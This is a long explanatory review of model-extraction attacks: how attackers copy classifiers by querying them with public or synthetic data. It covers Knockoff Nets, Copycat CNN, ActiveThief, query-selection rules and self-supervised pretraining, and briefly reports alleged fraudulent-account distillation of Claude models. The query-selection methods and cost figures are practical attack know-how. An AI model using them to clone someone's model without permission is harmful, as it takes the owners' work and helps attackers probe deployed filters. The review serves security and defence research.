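# Choosing query data for model extraction when the victim's training distribution is unknown

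## What is model extraction, and what does the attacker not know?

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means training a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. Companies often sell access to a model through a web interface. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and gets back a prediction, such as "cat, 90%", without seeing the model's parameters or training data. But each input and its prediction together make a labelled training example, and someone who collects enough of them can train a second model that behaves much like the first. The model under attack is the victim and the copy is the clone, though papers also call the clone a thief, student, substitute or surrogate model.

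The best inputs to send would be the victim's own training data, but the attacker rarely has it. Owners keep such data private, and a model is often valuable because nobody else has similar data. The attacker therefore has to choose other inputs to send.

### The extraction loop

An attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a batch of inputs.
2. They send the batch to the victim and record its answers.
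3. They train the clone to reproduce those answers.
4. They look at where the clone is still unsure or wrong, choose the next batch accordingly, and carry on until the query budget (the number of inputs they may send) runs out.

Many attacks skip the last step. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) presents the basic attack as two stages, querying and then training. Repeating the steps can save money, however. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers use earlier answers to design more informative queries, and so need fewer of them.

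Victim models differ in how much detail they return. A hard label gives only the top class, such as "cat". A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for lynx and 0.02 for dog. Some services return the top class with its score, or the five highest scores.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the attack in its present form in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which sold machine learning as a web service, and then copied those models through the query interface. Copying a digit classifier at Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a decision tree at BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. The copies matched the victim models on every input tested.

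Their simplest attack uses algebra to recover a logistic regression model, a standard model for yes-or-no questions. The model turns an input x with d numbers into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where the attacker wants to find the d weights w and the constant β. Rearranging gives log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each soft label gives one linear equation, and d + 1 random inputs are almost always enough to solve for w and β. When the service returned only hard labels, extraction still worked, but some models needed up to 100 times as many queries.

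Random inputs worked there because the attacker could work out the form of the model and had only a few numbers left to find. They mostly don't work for deep neural networks. When Kariyappa and colleagues sent pure noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the clone reached about a tenth of the victim's accuracy, roughly what guessing would achieve.

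### Who extracts models, and why

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the model's abilities without paying to develop them, or without paying for each query. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a private copy to test attacks on. For example, a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test as many messages as they like without being noticed, then send only those that pass.

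The largest alleged cases of theft involve language models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint cybersecurity advisory issued in September 2026, the US NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of the same practice and said that it shortens development and lowers costs. Both accounts come from one side of a commercial and political dispute.

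Researchers also extract models, usually ones they trained themselves, because they can only test a defence by attacking it. For these tests, it is often most useful to assume an attacker who knows more than a real one would. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks assuming little knowledge are more alarming in practice, but that attacks assuming a lot give a better estimate of the worst case a defence must withstand.

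### Measuring the distance between clone and victim

Training the clone requires a loss, a number that grows as the clone's answer differs more from the victim's. The usual losses come from information theory.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. If a model gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, and at complete certainty it is zero. When the clone's output for an input has high entropy, its prediction is uncertain, so that input is a natural candidate for the next query.

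KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is Σ Vᵢ log₂(Vᵢ/Cᵢ), where V is the victim's probabilities and C is the clone's. If the victim returns 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the clone returns 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.33 bits. It is zero only when the two sets match exactly, and it is not symmetric, so swapping victim and clone in this example gives 0.45 bits. Many attacks train on cross-entropy instead, −Σ Vᵢ log₂ Cᵢ, which equals the KL divergence plus the victim's entropy. Because the attacker cannot change the victim's entropy, minimising cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence.

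In that example the clone already picks the right animal, so with a hard label there would be no difference left to learn from, but the clone's probabilities still differ considerably from the victim's soft label.

Success after training also has two common measures, which can differ. Accuracy is how often the clone is right on the victim's task. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is how often the clone gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. Suppose the victim and the clone each get 90 of 100 test inputs right. If they make the same ten mistakes, agreement is 100%. If they make their mistakes on entirely different inputs, agreement is 80%. A thief mostly wants accuracy and would be happy to correct the victim's errors. The spammer needs agreement because they hope to exploit those errors.

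Agreement also has a ceiling, even when the attacker has all of the victim's training data. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the victim's exact training set for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and trained clones on it repeatedly. The clones agreed with the victim on about 93.4% of ordinary test pictures and 60.2% of images made of random pixels. Using the victim's random starting values and order of training examples raised these figures only to 93.7% and 65.7%, because calculations on graphics chips vary slightly from run to run. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs were tested.

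### The gap between P and Q

Call the distribution that produced the victim's training data P. Inputs from it are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. The attacker wants the clone's parameters θ that minimise

E[ L(V(x), C(x; θ)) ], with x drawn from P,

where V(x) is the victim's answer, C(x; θ) the clone's, L the loss, and E the average over inputs. They cannot draw from P. They can draw only from some other distribution Q, so what they actually minimise is

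E[ L(V(x), C(x; θ)) ], with x drawn from Q.

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) formulates the problem as this pair of objectives, with synthetic images in place of Q. A good solution to one objective may not be a good solution to the other.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A bank's model approves applicants with high income and low debt, and refuses everyone else. The attacker's only data come from a lender whose applicants all have low debt.

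| Applicant | Share of Q | Share of P | Victim | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 50% | 30% | approve | approve |
| Low income, low debt | 50% | 20% | refuse | refuse |
| Low income, high debt | 0% | 10% | refuse | refuse |
| High income, high debt | 0% | 40% | refuse | approve |

In the attacker's data, income alone predicts every answer, so the clone learns the rule "approve if income is high". It agrees with the victim on 100% of Q but only 60% of P. More queries from Q would not help, because every applicant in Q has low debt. The attacker would not notice the problem, because every check they can run uses Q.

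Now suppose 1% of Q is people with high income and high debt. A thousand random queries from Q would include about ten of them, which may or may not be enough to correct the rule. An attacker who could identify them before querying would use much more of the query budget on them. Choosing queries well can therefore make up for a Q that covers P thinly, but if Q leaves out part of P altogether, the attacker needs different inputs.

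The same thing happens with real networks. Truong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 victim to 95.5% accuracy and extracted it with several public datasets. The clone reached 93.5% with CIFAR-100, whose photographs come from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10, but the best clone reached only 66.6% with pictures of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. How much accuracy is lost to poorly matched queries also depends on the task. When the victim was trained on the house numbers, a clone reached over 84% accuracy using completely random inputs. Truong and colleagues suspect that recognising digits is an easier problem.

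If Q is close to P, the victim has little protection left. The defence paper *Isolation and Induction* (2023) calls extraction generally inevitable when the two distributions are close enough and the budget is sufficient, because the victim has to answer well on P for its honest users.

### Methods borrowed from neighbouring fields

Most ways of coping with this gap started out as ways of saving on labels or shrinking models.

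Active learning means choosing which unlabelled inputs to have labelled, so that a model learns the most from each label. Suppose the victim says "no" to every number below some secret cut-off between 0 and 1, and "yes" above it. Locating the cut-off to within 0.001 takes about a thousand labels if the numbers are chosen at random, but only ten if the learner asks about 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that extraction is essentially this process with the victim as the labeller. Active learners often pick from a pool of real inputs, but an attacker who does not know P may have no suitable pool, so they think extraction better matches the variant in which the learner makes up its own inputs. A human labeller might well give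 up on a meaningless made-up image, but a web service returns a label regardless.

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. An attacker with 10,000 photographs and a budget of 250 queries could train the clone on the victim's 250 answers and on the clone's own predictions for the other 9,750 photographs.

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model on the soft labels of a large "teacher", usually to get a model that needs less computation. A company might distil a large image classifier into one that fits on a phone. Often it first softens the teacher's answers with a setting called temperature. At temperature 2, it takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the less likely class counts for more. The training step is much the same as in extraction, but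 a company distilling its own model normally has the training data and access to the teacher's internals, both of which an attacker lacks.

### What the attacker may know

"Unknown distribution" covers a range of situations. From least knowledge to most:

- Only the input format. The attacker knows that the victim accepts, say, colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. If they have no real data at all, every query must be synthetic, which is called data-free extraction.
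- The class names. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker can generally work out the possible labels by querying and reading the answers. Names like "stop sign" and "no overtaking" tell the attacker what kind of picture to look for.
- One real example per class, or a handful. The attacker can multiply these. An early method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, shifts each example slightly in the direction that most increases the clone's loss and sends the result to the victim. In tests by Kariyappa and colleagues, it produced a clone with only 0.13 times the victim's accuracy on traffic signs.
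- A related pool of unlabelled data, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 victim. Such public stand-ins are surrogate data, and the best-known attack to use them is Knockoff Nets.
- Part of the training data. Kariyappa and colleagues measured what this is worth to their own attack, which otherwise uses no real data. A hundred random training examples raised the clone from 0.91–0.99 of the victim's accuracy to 0.97–1.0, and cut the number of queries by a factor of 2 to 24.

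An attacker who starts from a pre-trained network is hard to place on this scale. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes a very weak attacker, who knows neither what the victim is for nor what its output classes mean, but who builds the clone on a public network already trained on a large collection of images. If those images resemble the victim's training images, the attacker has some knowledge of P. Oliynyk and colleagues found that papers often do not report whether the clone started from a pre-trained network.

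### Why papers mean different things by "unknown"

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Only a small fraction stated what the attacker was assumed to know, and in some of those the experiments did not match the statement. They had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments, and found several disagreements over definitions.

A common set-up splits a dataset in half, trains the victim on one half and gives the other half to the attacker. Both halves come from P, so Q equals P and there is no gap between them to overcome. Some authors say this attacker lacks the training data, which is true in the sense that the two halves share no pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues class this attacker with those who hold original data.

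Papers on defences also differ in how they separate attackers who know the training distribution from those who do not. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) calls an attacker "distribution-aware" if the queries share semantic content with the training data, and "knowledge-limited" if they do not. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) classifies attackers by dataset instead. Its knowledgeable attacker samples from the victim's own distribution, possibly including some of the same pictures, and its limited attacker uses any other dataset. An attacker who sends CIFAR-100 pictures to a CIFAR-10 victim therefore has limited knowledge under the dataset definition. Under the content definition, this attacker could arguably fit either category, because both datasets were drawn from the same larger one.

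Researchers disagree about which attacks count as "data-free". One attack described that way uses artificial images of random shapes on coloured backgrounds to guide its generator, the network that produces the queries. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) argues that this violates the truly data-free setting. Oliynyk and colleagues define the term more loosely, calling an attack data-free if the clone never trains on real data, even if the generator did.

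These differences make it risky to compare reported accuracies. An attack that gets 90% with half of the original dataset may be much weaker than one that gets 80% with noise. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only when they assume the same knowledge of the data, the victim's outputs and its architecture. Few attacks can be compared this way. Of the 24 combinations of assumptions they distinguish, a quarter have no published attack and none has more than 11 papers. The least studied assumption about data is that the attacker has images of the same kind as the victim's training data but from a different source, which Oliynyk and colleagues think may be the most practical assumption for images.

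## Can a public dataset stand in for the unknown training data?

A public dataset can often stand in for the unknown training data. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups copied image classifiers by querying them with general photographs from the internet, and the clones usually kept more than 80% of the victim's accuracy. Results were much worse when the photographs were all alike, or when the victim had not started from the same kind of pre-trained network as the clone.

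### Why unrelated photographs work

A classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes, including regions far from any of its training data. If someone sends a photograph of a teapot to a bird classifier, it still returns a probability for every species. Suppose it gives 0.30 to a species with a long curved beak and 0.02 to a small round one. This suggests that the victim treats curves like the spout's as evidence for the first species, even though the probabilities are useless as a description of the teapot. A clone that learns to give the same answer has to learn a similar association.

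Almost any large set of photographs contains edges, curves, fur, shadows and repeated textures, so what a clone learns from images of teapots can carry over to images of birds. A clone that starts from a pre-trained network can already detect most of these features, so it mainly has to learn from the victim's answers how the victim combines them.

In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024), student models learned from abstract patterns drawn by small graphics programs. The patterns worked best when the teacher assigned them to all its classes about equally often, and in many cases they also had to include enough examples near the boundaries between classes. Students still needed the fewest examples when trained on the teacher's original data.

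### Copycat CNN

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, were among the first to copy a deep network this way. A tiny, invisible change to an image can flip a network's answer, and they took this as a sign that networks do not need to operate on data from their own task. They reasoned that a clone might not need to train on such data either.

Their pool was about 3.4 million images from ImageNet and Microsoft COCO, two large public collections of photographs. They sent every image to the victim, recorded only the top class, and fine-tuned a pre-trained network on the labeled images. Of the four victims, three were models they had trained themselves, with the same architecture as the clone, and the fourth was a commercial service.

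| Victim's task | Classes copied | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 83.0% |
| Animals and vehicles | 9 | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Crosswalks in satellite images | 2 | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Emotion API | 7 | 35.1% | 34.1% |

ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, which makes the result in the second row less surprising. The facial-expression clone started from a network trained to recognise faces, so the attacker knew something about the task. The crosswalk result is probably the best evidence that unrelated images can work, although the task had only two classes, so there was less to copy.

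Correia-Silva and colleagues also trained networks on a smaller set of relevant pictures. For animals and vehicles, a network trained on the correct labels reached 82.1%, while one trained on the victim's labels for the same pictures reached 90.0%, even though some of those labels were wrong.

Copying the Azure service cost $342 and took four days. The result is hard to interpret because the service classified only 35.1% of the test faces correctly, and the experiment measured the copy's accuracy rather than how often it agreed with the service.

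### Classes that the pool never triggers

The Azure service could also recognise contempt, but it gave that label to fewer than 60 of the 3.4 million images, so Correia-Silva and colleagues dropped the class. Their clone therefore could not recognise contempt, and the accuracy figures above do not reflect this.

Classes that the victim rarely assigns to the queries cause a milder version of the problem. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 victim with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The victim classed few of them as deer or horses, and the clone's accuracy was 11 points below the victim's on deer and 17 on horses, but only 2 on cars.

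Random noise is an extreme case, and Kariyappa and colleagues' clone learned almost nothing from it. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *ACTIVETHIEF* that the victim hardly ever predicts many of its classes when queried with noise, so the clone never learns to identify them.

If the victim never ranks a class first on the public data, soft labels reduce the damage, because the class still receives some probability and the clone can learn what raises or lowers it. With hard labels, the class would not appear in the clone's training labels at all.

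An attacker can count how often each class comes up, but evening out the counts is harder. Correia-Silva and colleagues discarded more than 40% of their images to match the victim's own class proportions, but the clone did not improve, perhaps because it had fewer images to learn from. Adding images for rare classes seems more promising, and Atli and colleagues expected a realistic attacker to try it. This is much easier if the attacker knows that the missing class is "horse" than if the service calls it "class 7". *CaBaGe* (2024) applies the same idea to synthetic images. It generates more images than it needs, uses the clone to predict their classes, and sends equal numbers from each class. If a class has too few images, it fills the gap with others.

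### Knockoff Nets

Copycat CNN used millions of queries against victims with few classes, while *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) used 60,000 queries against victims with up to 256 classes. In the main experiments of *Knockoff Nets*, the attacker received soft labels but did not know the victim's architecture, its training data or what its classes meant.

They trained four victims: one for 256 kinds of object, one for 200 bird species, one for 67 kinds of indoor scene, and one for five grades of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their surrogate data was either 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet or 550,000 from OpenImages, a collection gathered from the photo site Flickr. In the simplest version, the attacker picked photographs at random. The table gives the results of this version with ImageNet, along with those of the adaptive method described below.

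| Victim's task | Victim's classes found in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Clone, random choice | Clone, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Birds | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| Indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| Retinas | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

The bird result is striking because the clone trained on ImageNet had never seen most of the species it was tested on. A clone trained on the victim's own bird pictures scored 70.3%, barely more than the ImageNet clone, but it needed only about 6,000 queries, a tenth as many.

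Choosing images at random from OpenImages worked about equally well, with clones reaching 81–93% of the victims' accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues concluded that any large, varied set of images would work.

They also copied a commercial face-analysis service for about $30. The service returned nothing for pictures without a face, so they queried it with two collections of face images. The attacker in that test therefore knew what the victim was for.

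### The adaptive policy

Choosing photos at random may waste queries, for example by sending hundreds of dog photos to a bird classifier. Orekondy and colleagues therefore let the attacker learn which kinds of photos were worth sending.

The method needs a pool whose images already have labels, such as "goldfinch" or "teapot". These labels need not match the victim's classes. They form a tree, with broad groups such as "animal" near the top and specific labels at the ends of the branches. Each round goes as follows:

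1. Starting at the top, the attacker picks a branch at random, then a smaller branch, until they reach a label. At first every label is equally likely.
2. They send the victim some photographs with that label.
3. They compute a reward from the answers.
4. They make the branches they followed more likely if the reward was above its recent average, and less likely if it was below.

Each branch z has a score H(z), and its probability π(z) is e^H(z) divided by the sum of the same quantity over z and its siblings. After a reward r, with recent average r̄, the scores change by

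- chosen branch: H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z))
- each sibling: H(z′) ← H(z′) − α(r − r̄)π(z′)

where α is one divided by the number of times the attacker has chosen z. (The published paper has a plus sign in the second line, but the standard form of this rule has a minus.) Suppose "bird" and "vehicle" both start with a score of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. The attacker tries "bird" for the first time and gets a reward 0.4 above average. The scores become 0.2 and −0.2, and the probability of choosing "bird" next time rises to 0.60.

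The reward can combine three parts:

- Certainty is the victim's highest probability minus its second highest. An answer of 0.90 for one species and 0.08 for the next scores 0.82. A confident answer suggests that the photograph resembles the victim's training data.
- Diversity is high when the victim gives some classes more probability than they have recently been getting. It keeps the attacker from sending goldfinches for ever.
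- Loss is the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the clone's, so it favours photographs that the clone still gets wrong.

The gains from adaptive choice were modest, between 0.3 and 4.5 percentage points with OpenImages and up to 3.4 points on three victims with ImageNet. On the retina victim with ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3.1 points, although Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The retina victim returned high-confidence predictions for almost any photograph, so the certainty reward could not separate useful queries from useless ones.

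The policy worked much better when the pool of 2.2 million images included the victims' own training pictures. For birds, it needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 60,000. But a real attacker does not have that pool. In the more realistic tests, the biggest reduction in queries the paper highlights is a factor of 1.5, for birds with OpenImages.

An attacker who did not know the victim's task could probably also guess it from the learned probabilities. For the bird classifier, the policy came to favour ImageNet labels such as "goldfinch", "house finch" and "indigo bunting".

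### Does it only work because the datasets overlap?

Atli and colleagues argued that these experiments favoured the attacker. They first repeated the attack with 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and got similar results for objects and birds, then changed the conditions.

With retina photographs as the pool, clones of the other victims reached only 3.9–41.9% accuracy. A pool therefore has to be varied, and it helps if it includes classes similar to the victim's. The Knockoff Nets results partly fit this view. The clone kept 96% of the victim's accuracy on objects, where ImageNet shared the most classes with the victim, and 82% on retinas, where it shared none.

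Shared class names are a crude measure of overlap, though. ImageNet has only 1% of the bird victim's species, but it has many other birds. Overlap also does not explain one of Atli and colleagues' results. ImageNet shares no classes with their traffic-sign victim, yet the clone reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with the victim's 98.1%.

That victim, like the clone, started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. When Atli and colleagues trained a small traffic-sign network from scratch, it reached 91.5%, but its clone reached only 54.5%. The task and the pool were the same in both tests, so the overlap had not changed. A difference in architecture alone doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because a clone with another pre-trained architecture still reached 90.1% against the first victim. The most likely explanation is that two networks with the same pre-training respond to similar features,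 which makes one much easier to copy into the other. If so, the early results are weaker evidence about victims trained from scratch.

Hard labels also reduce the clone's accuracy, especially when there are many classes. In Atli and colleagues' tests, the bird clone's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% when the victim returned only its top class, while the traffic-sign clone lost less than a percentage point. Orekondy and colleagues had found a smaller effect, with their object clone losing 16–24% of its accuracy, compared with about 39% for Atli and colleagues' object clone.

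### Ranking a pool with the clone's own predictions

The adaptive policy needs a labelled pool because it chooses between labels, but active learning methods choose individual images and need no labels. After each batch of queries, the attacker runs the current clone on every image left in the pool, which requires no queries to the victim, and uses the clone's outputs to choose the next batch.

Write Cₖ(x) for the probability that the clone gives class k on input x, and C(x) for the full list of probabilities. There are four common rules:

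- Uncertainty: choose the inputs with the highest entropy, −Σₖ Cₖ(x) log₂ Cₖ(x).
- Margin: choose the inputs with the smallest gap between the clone's highest and second-highest probabilities.
- k-centre: for each input x, find the already queried input q whose clone output is closest, and compute ‖C(x) − C(q)‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Choose the input for which this is largest, count it as queried, and repeat until there are k inputs.
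- Boundary distance: find a slightly altered input x̂ that the clone puts in a different class, and choose the inputs with the smallest ‖x − x̂‖². An algorithm called DeepFool finds x̂ by repeatedly taking the shortest step that looks likely to change the clone's answer. The attacker sends x to the victim, and never sends x̂.

Suppose the clone has three classes (cat, dog and ship) and three images are left in the pool. The attacker has already queried two images, for which the clone now outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). The boundary distances are invented because they depend on the clone's internals.

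| Image | Clone's output | Entropy | Margin | Distance to nearest queried output | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.57 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.6 |

The four rules give four different orders:

- Uncertainty: B, A, C. The clone has the least idea about B.
- Margin: A, B, C. The clone is nearly torn between cat and dog on A, and this rule ignores the third class.
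- k-centre: C, A, B. The attacker has not yet queried anything that the clone takes for a ship.
- Boundary distance: A, C, B. The clone is 90% sure about C, but a fairly small change to the image would still flip its answer.

Uncertainty, margin and boundary distance score each image separately, so they can fill a batch with near-copies. If the pool has fifty pictures much like B, ranking by uncertainty will put all fifty at the top. The k-centre rule avoids this because once the attacker has chosen one of them, the other forty-nine are close to a queried output. But k-centre can pick an image just because it is unusual, even if the clone already classifies it correctly.

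### What ActiveThief gained

Pal and colleagues tested three of these rules (all but margin) in ActiveThief, along with a combination intended to fix both weaknesses. The combination first uses boundary distance to shortlist as many examples as the whole query budget allows, then uses k-centre to pick a varied batch from the shortlist.

They used a pool of 120,000 small, unlabelled ImageNet images and kept 20,000 of them for validation. The victims recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 objects and traffic signs, and returned hard labels. The attacker used a tenth of the query budget on random images, then chose the rest over ten rounds, retraining the clone from scratch each time. The table shows the clone's agreement with the victim.

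| Victim | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | k-centre | Boundary distance | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 91.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Digits | 30,000 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.8% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Traffic signs | 10,000 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 70.9% | 72.7% | 70.8% |
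| Traffic signs | 30,000 | 83.8% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 84.0% | 86.7% |

Across three victims and five budgets, the combination did best in 8 of the 15 experiments, k-centre in 5, boundary distance in 2 and random choice in none. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of active learning, because random choice had to beat all four other methods to come first, and an attacker can't know beforehand which of them will do best. With 10,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 victim, random choice beat three of the four.

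With 30,000 queries, the combination beat random choice by 0.8 to 2.9 points. Buying more queries usually helped more than selecting them carefully. Against the traffic-sign victim, going from 10,000 random queries to 15,000 raised agreement by 10 points. Selection can still reduce the number of queries an attacker has to buy. On traffic signs, k-centre reached 81.0% agreement with 15,000 queries, while random choice reached 79.5% with 20,000.

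Soft labels raised agreement more than any of the selection rules did. With 10,000 queries, they raised it from 72.7% to 86.9% on traffic signs and from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10. If only one of two available services returns probabilities, an attacker should probably consider that before deciding how to rank the pool.

Pal and colleagues also used Wikipedia text to copy three text classifiers, which sorted film reviews by sentiment or news articles by topic. With 30,000 queries, choosing queries by k-centre beat choosing them at random by 1.6 to 3.7 points. They did not try the rules based on DeepFool, which is hard to adapt to text.

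### When uncertainty wastes queries

Choosing queries by uncertainty, the most obvious method, did worse than random choice in 6 of ActiveThief's 15 image experiments, probably because the query pool did not come from the victim's training distribution.

In ordinary active learning, the pool usually contains the kind of input that the model will be used on. If a bird classifier is unsure about a picture in a pool of birds, the picture probably shows a bird that resembles two species, and the right label will help to separate them. In a pool of general photographs, the classifier may be unsure because the picture doesn't show a bird.

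Querying the victim with a volcano photo teaches the clone little about birds. The victim may well return nearly equal probabilities for all 200 species. A clone that learns this answer perfectly will always have high entropy on volcanoes, so other volcano photos will stay near the top of the ranking. With hard labels, the clone instead learns to assign the volcano to whichever species happened to score highest, which matches the victim's behavior but matters little for pictures of birds.

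Orekondy and colleagues saw this effect when they rewarded the adaptive policy for finding photographs that left the victim uncertain. The policy did poorly, which they attributed to irrelevant images. Their certainty reward instead favors photographs with a large gap between the victim's top two class probabilities, whereas the margin rule favors those with a small gap between the clone's.

Preferring queries the victim is certain about seems to conflict with the evidence from distillation that examples near the boundaries are often vital. But a query has to be relevant to the victim's task as well as informative to the clone. When the pool comes from the victim's training distribution, every input is relevant, so the attacker only has to look for informative ones. With a public pool, the victim's certainty roughly indicates whether an input is relevant, and the clone's loss roughly indicates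 how much it still has to learn. This is probably why Orekondy and colleagues used all the rewards together when the pool was unrelated to the victim's data, but certainty alone when the pool contained that data. Marich, a later attack, tries to measure informativeness more directly, using mutual information.

### What has changed since 2020

The early papers mostly assumed that the attacker has no pictures relevant to the victim's task, although someone copying a bird classifier can easily download bird pictures. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that only 18% of the attacks it reviewed used relevant pictures from another source, while 49% used unrelated ones. In its experiments, relevant pictures worked very well, even when they were noticeably more complex than the victim's training data. The assumption is more reasonable for data that is harder to collect, such as medical scans.

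Attackers also have better networks to start from. Researchers often gave the clone the same architecture as the victim, partly for convenience and because they thought the choice mattered little. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) instead assumes an attacker who downloads an openly available pre-trained model and fine-tunes it on the victim's answers. Pre-training mattered a lot in Atli and colleagues' tests, so the starting network may affect the result more than the queries do.

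Army of Thieves also trains the clone on images from the public pool that the attacker never sends to the victim. Attacks that generate their own queries need no pool, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* puts the number of queries they need in the millions, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. Shafran and colleagues later ran a controlled comparison to find out how much the choice of queries contributes.

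Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard attack. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it with adaptive sampling. But the paper gives the attacker a fifth of the dataset that supplied the victim's training data, so the query data and the training data come from the same distribution.

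## How do inputs that are never queried help?

An attacker usually has far more inputs than they can query. In the main Knockoff Nets experiments, the larger pool held 1.2 million photographs and the budget was 60,000 queries, so 95% of the pool was never queried. The attacker doesn't have the victim's outputs for these inputs, but can still use them in two ways.

Before querying, the attacker can train a network on the whole pool to learn a representation, a list of numbers for each input, with similar inputs getting similar lists. The clone can then build on this representation instead of learning from scratch, and the representation also helps the attacker choose which inputs to query. After the query budget runs out, the attacker can guess the victim's answers to the remaining inputs and train the clone on those guesses.

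Guessing labels for unqueried inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries needed when the pool comes from the victim's training distribution. With other pools, it sometimes makes the clone worse.

### Learning features without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers the attacker already has. Jagielski and colleagues rotated each photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained the clone to predict the rotation. A network would struggle to tell that a dog is upside down without features that respond to legs and heads, and those features also help it classify dogs.

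Their clone had two outputs, one for the class and one for the rotation, which shared every layer except the last. For N images, the rotation loss is

(1/4N) Σᵢ Σⱼ H(j, r(Rⱼ(xᵢ))),

where Rⱼ(xᵢ) is image i in its j-th rotation, r gives the clone's probabilities for the four rotations, and H is cross-entropy. The attacker adds this to the ordinary loss on the images that the victim has labelled.

The victim was trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker queried it with a tenth of ImageNet, about 130,000 images, and used the rest only for the rotation puzzle. Adding the puzzle raised a large clone's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five highest-ranked classes) from 84.8% to 86.2%, but a smaller clone gained almost nothing. Querying all of ImageNet raised the large clone's accuracy to 94.3%, so the puzzle provided about a seventh of the gain that came from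 querying the remaining images.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, tried several other puzzles, including SimCLR, a contrastive method. SimCLR makes randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of each image, then trains the network to represent versions of the same image similarly and versions of different images differently. After pretraining, the attacker queries the images on which the clone has the highest entropy, retrains the clone and repeats.

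They attacked two of Clarifai's own models and two they had trained on Microsoft's Azure. The table shows agreement with the victim.

| Victim | Attacker's pool | Queries | Cost | Random choice | SimCLR, then entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, images unsafe for work (2 classes) | 5,000 images from the internet | 1,080 | $1.30 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Clarifai, content moderation (5 classes) | 15,000 images from the internet | 960 | $1.15 | 79.7% | 85.1% |
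| Azure, flowers (17 classes) | 6,146 photographs of 102 flower types | 1,500 | $3 | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Azure, traffic signs (43 classes) | The victim's training images | 4,000 | $8 | 41.8% | 46.6% |

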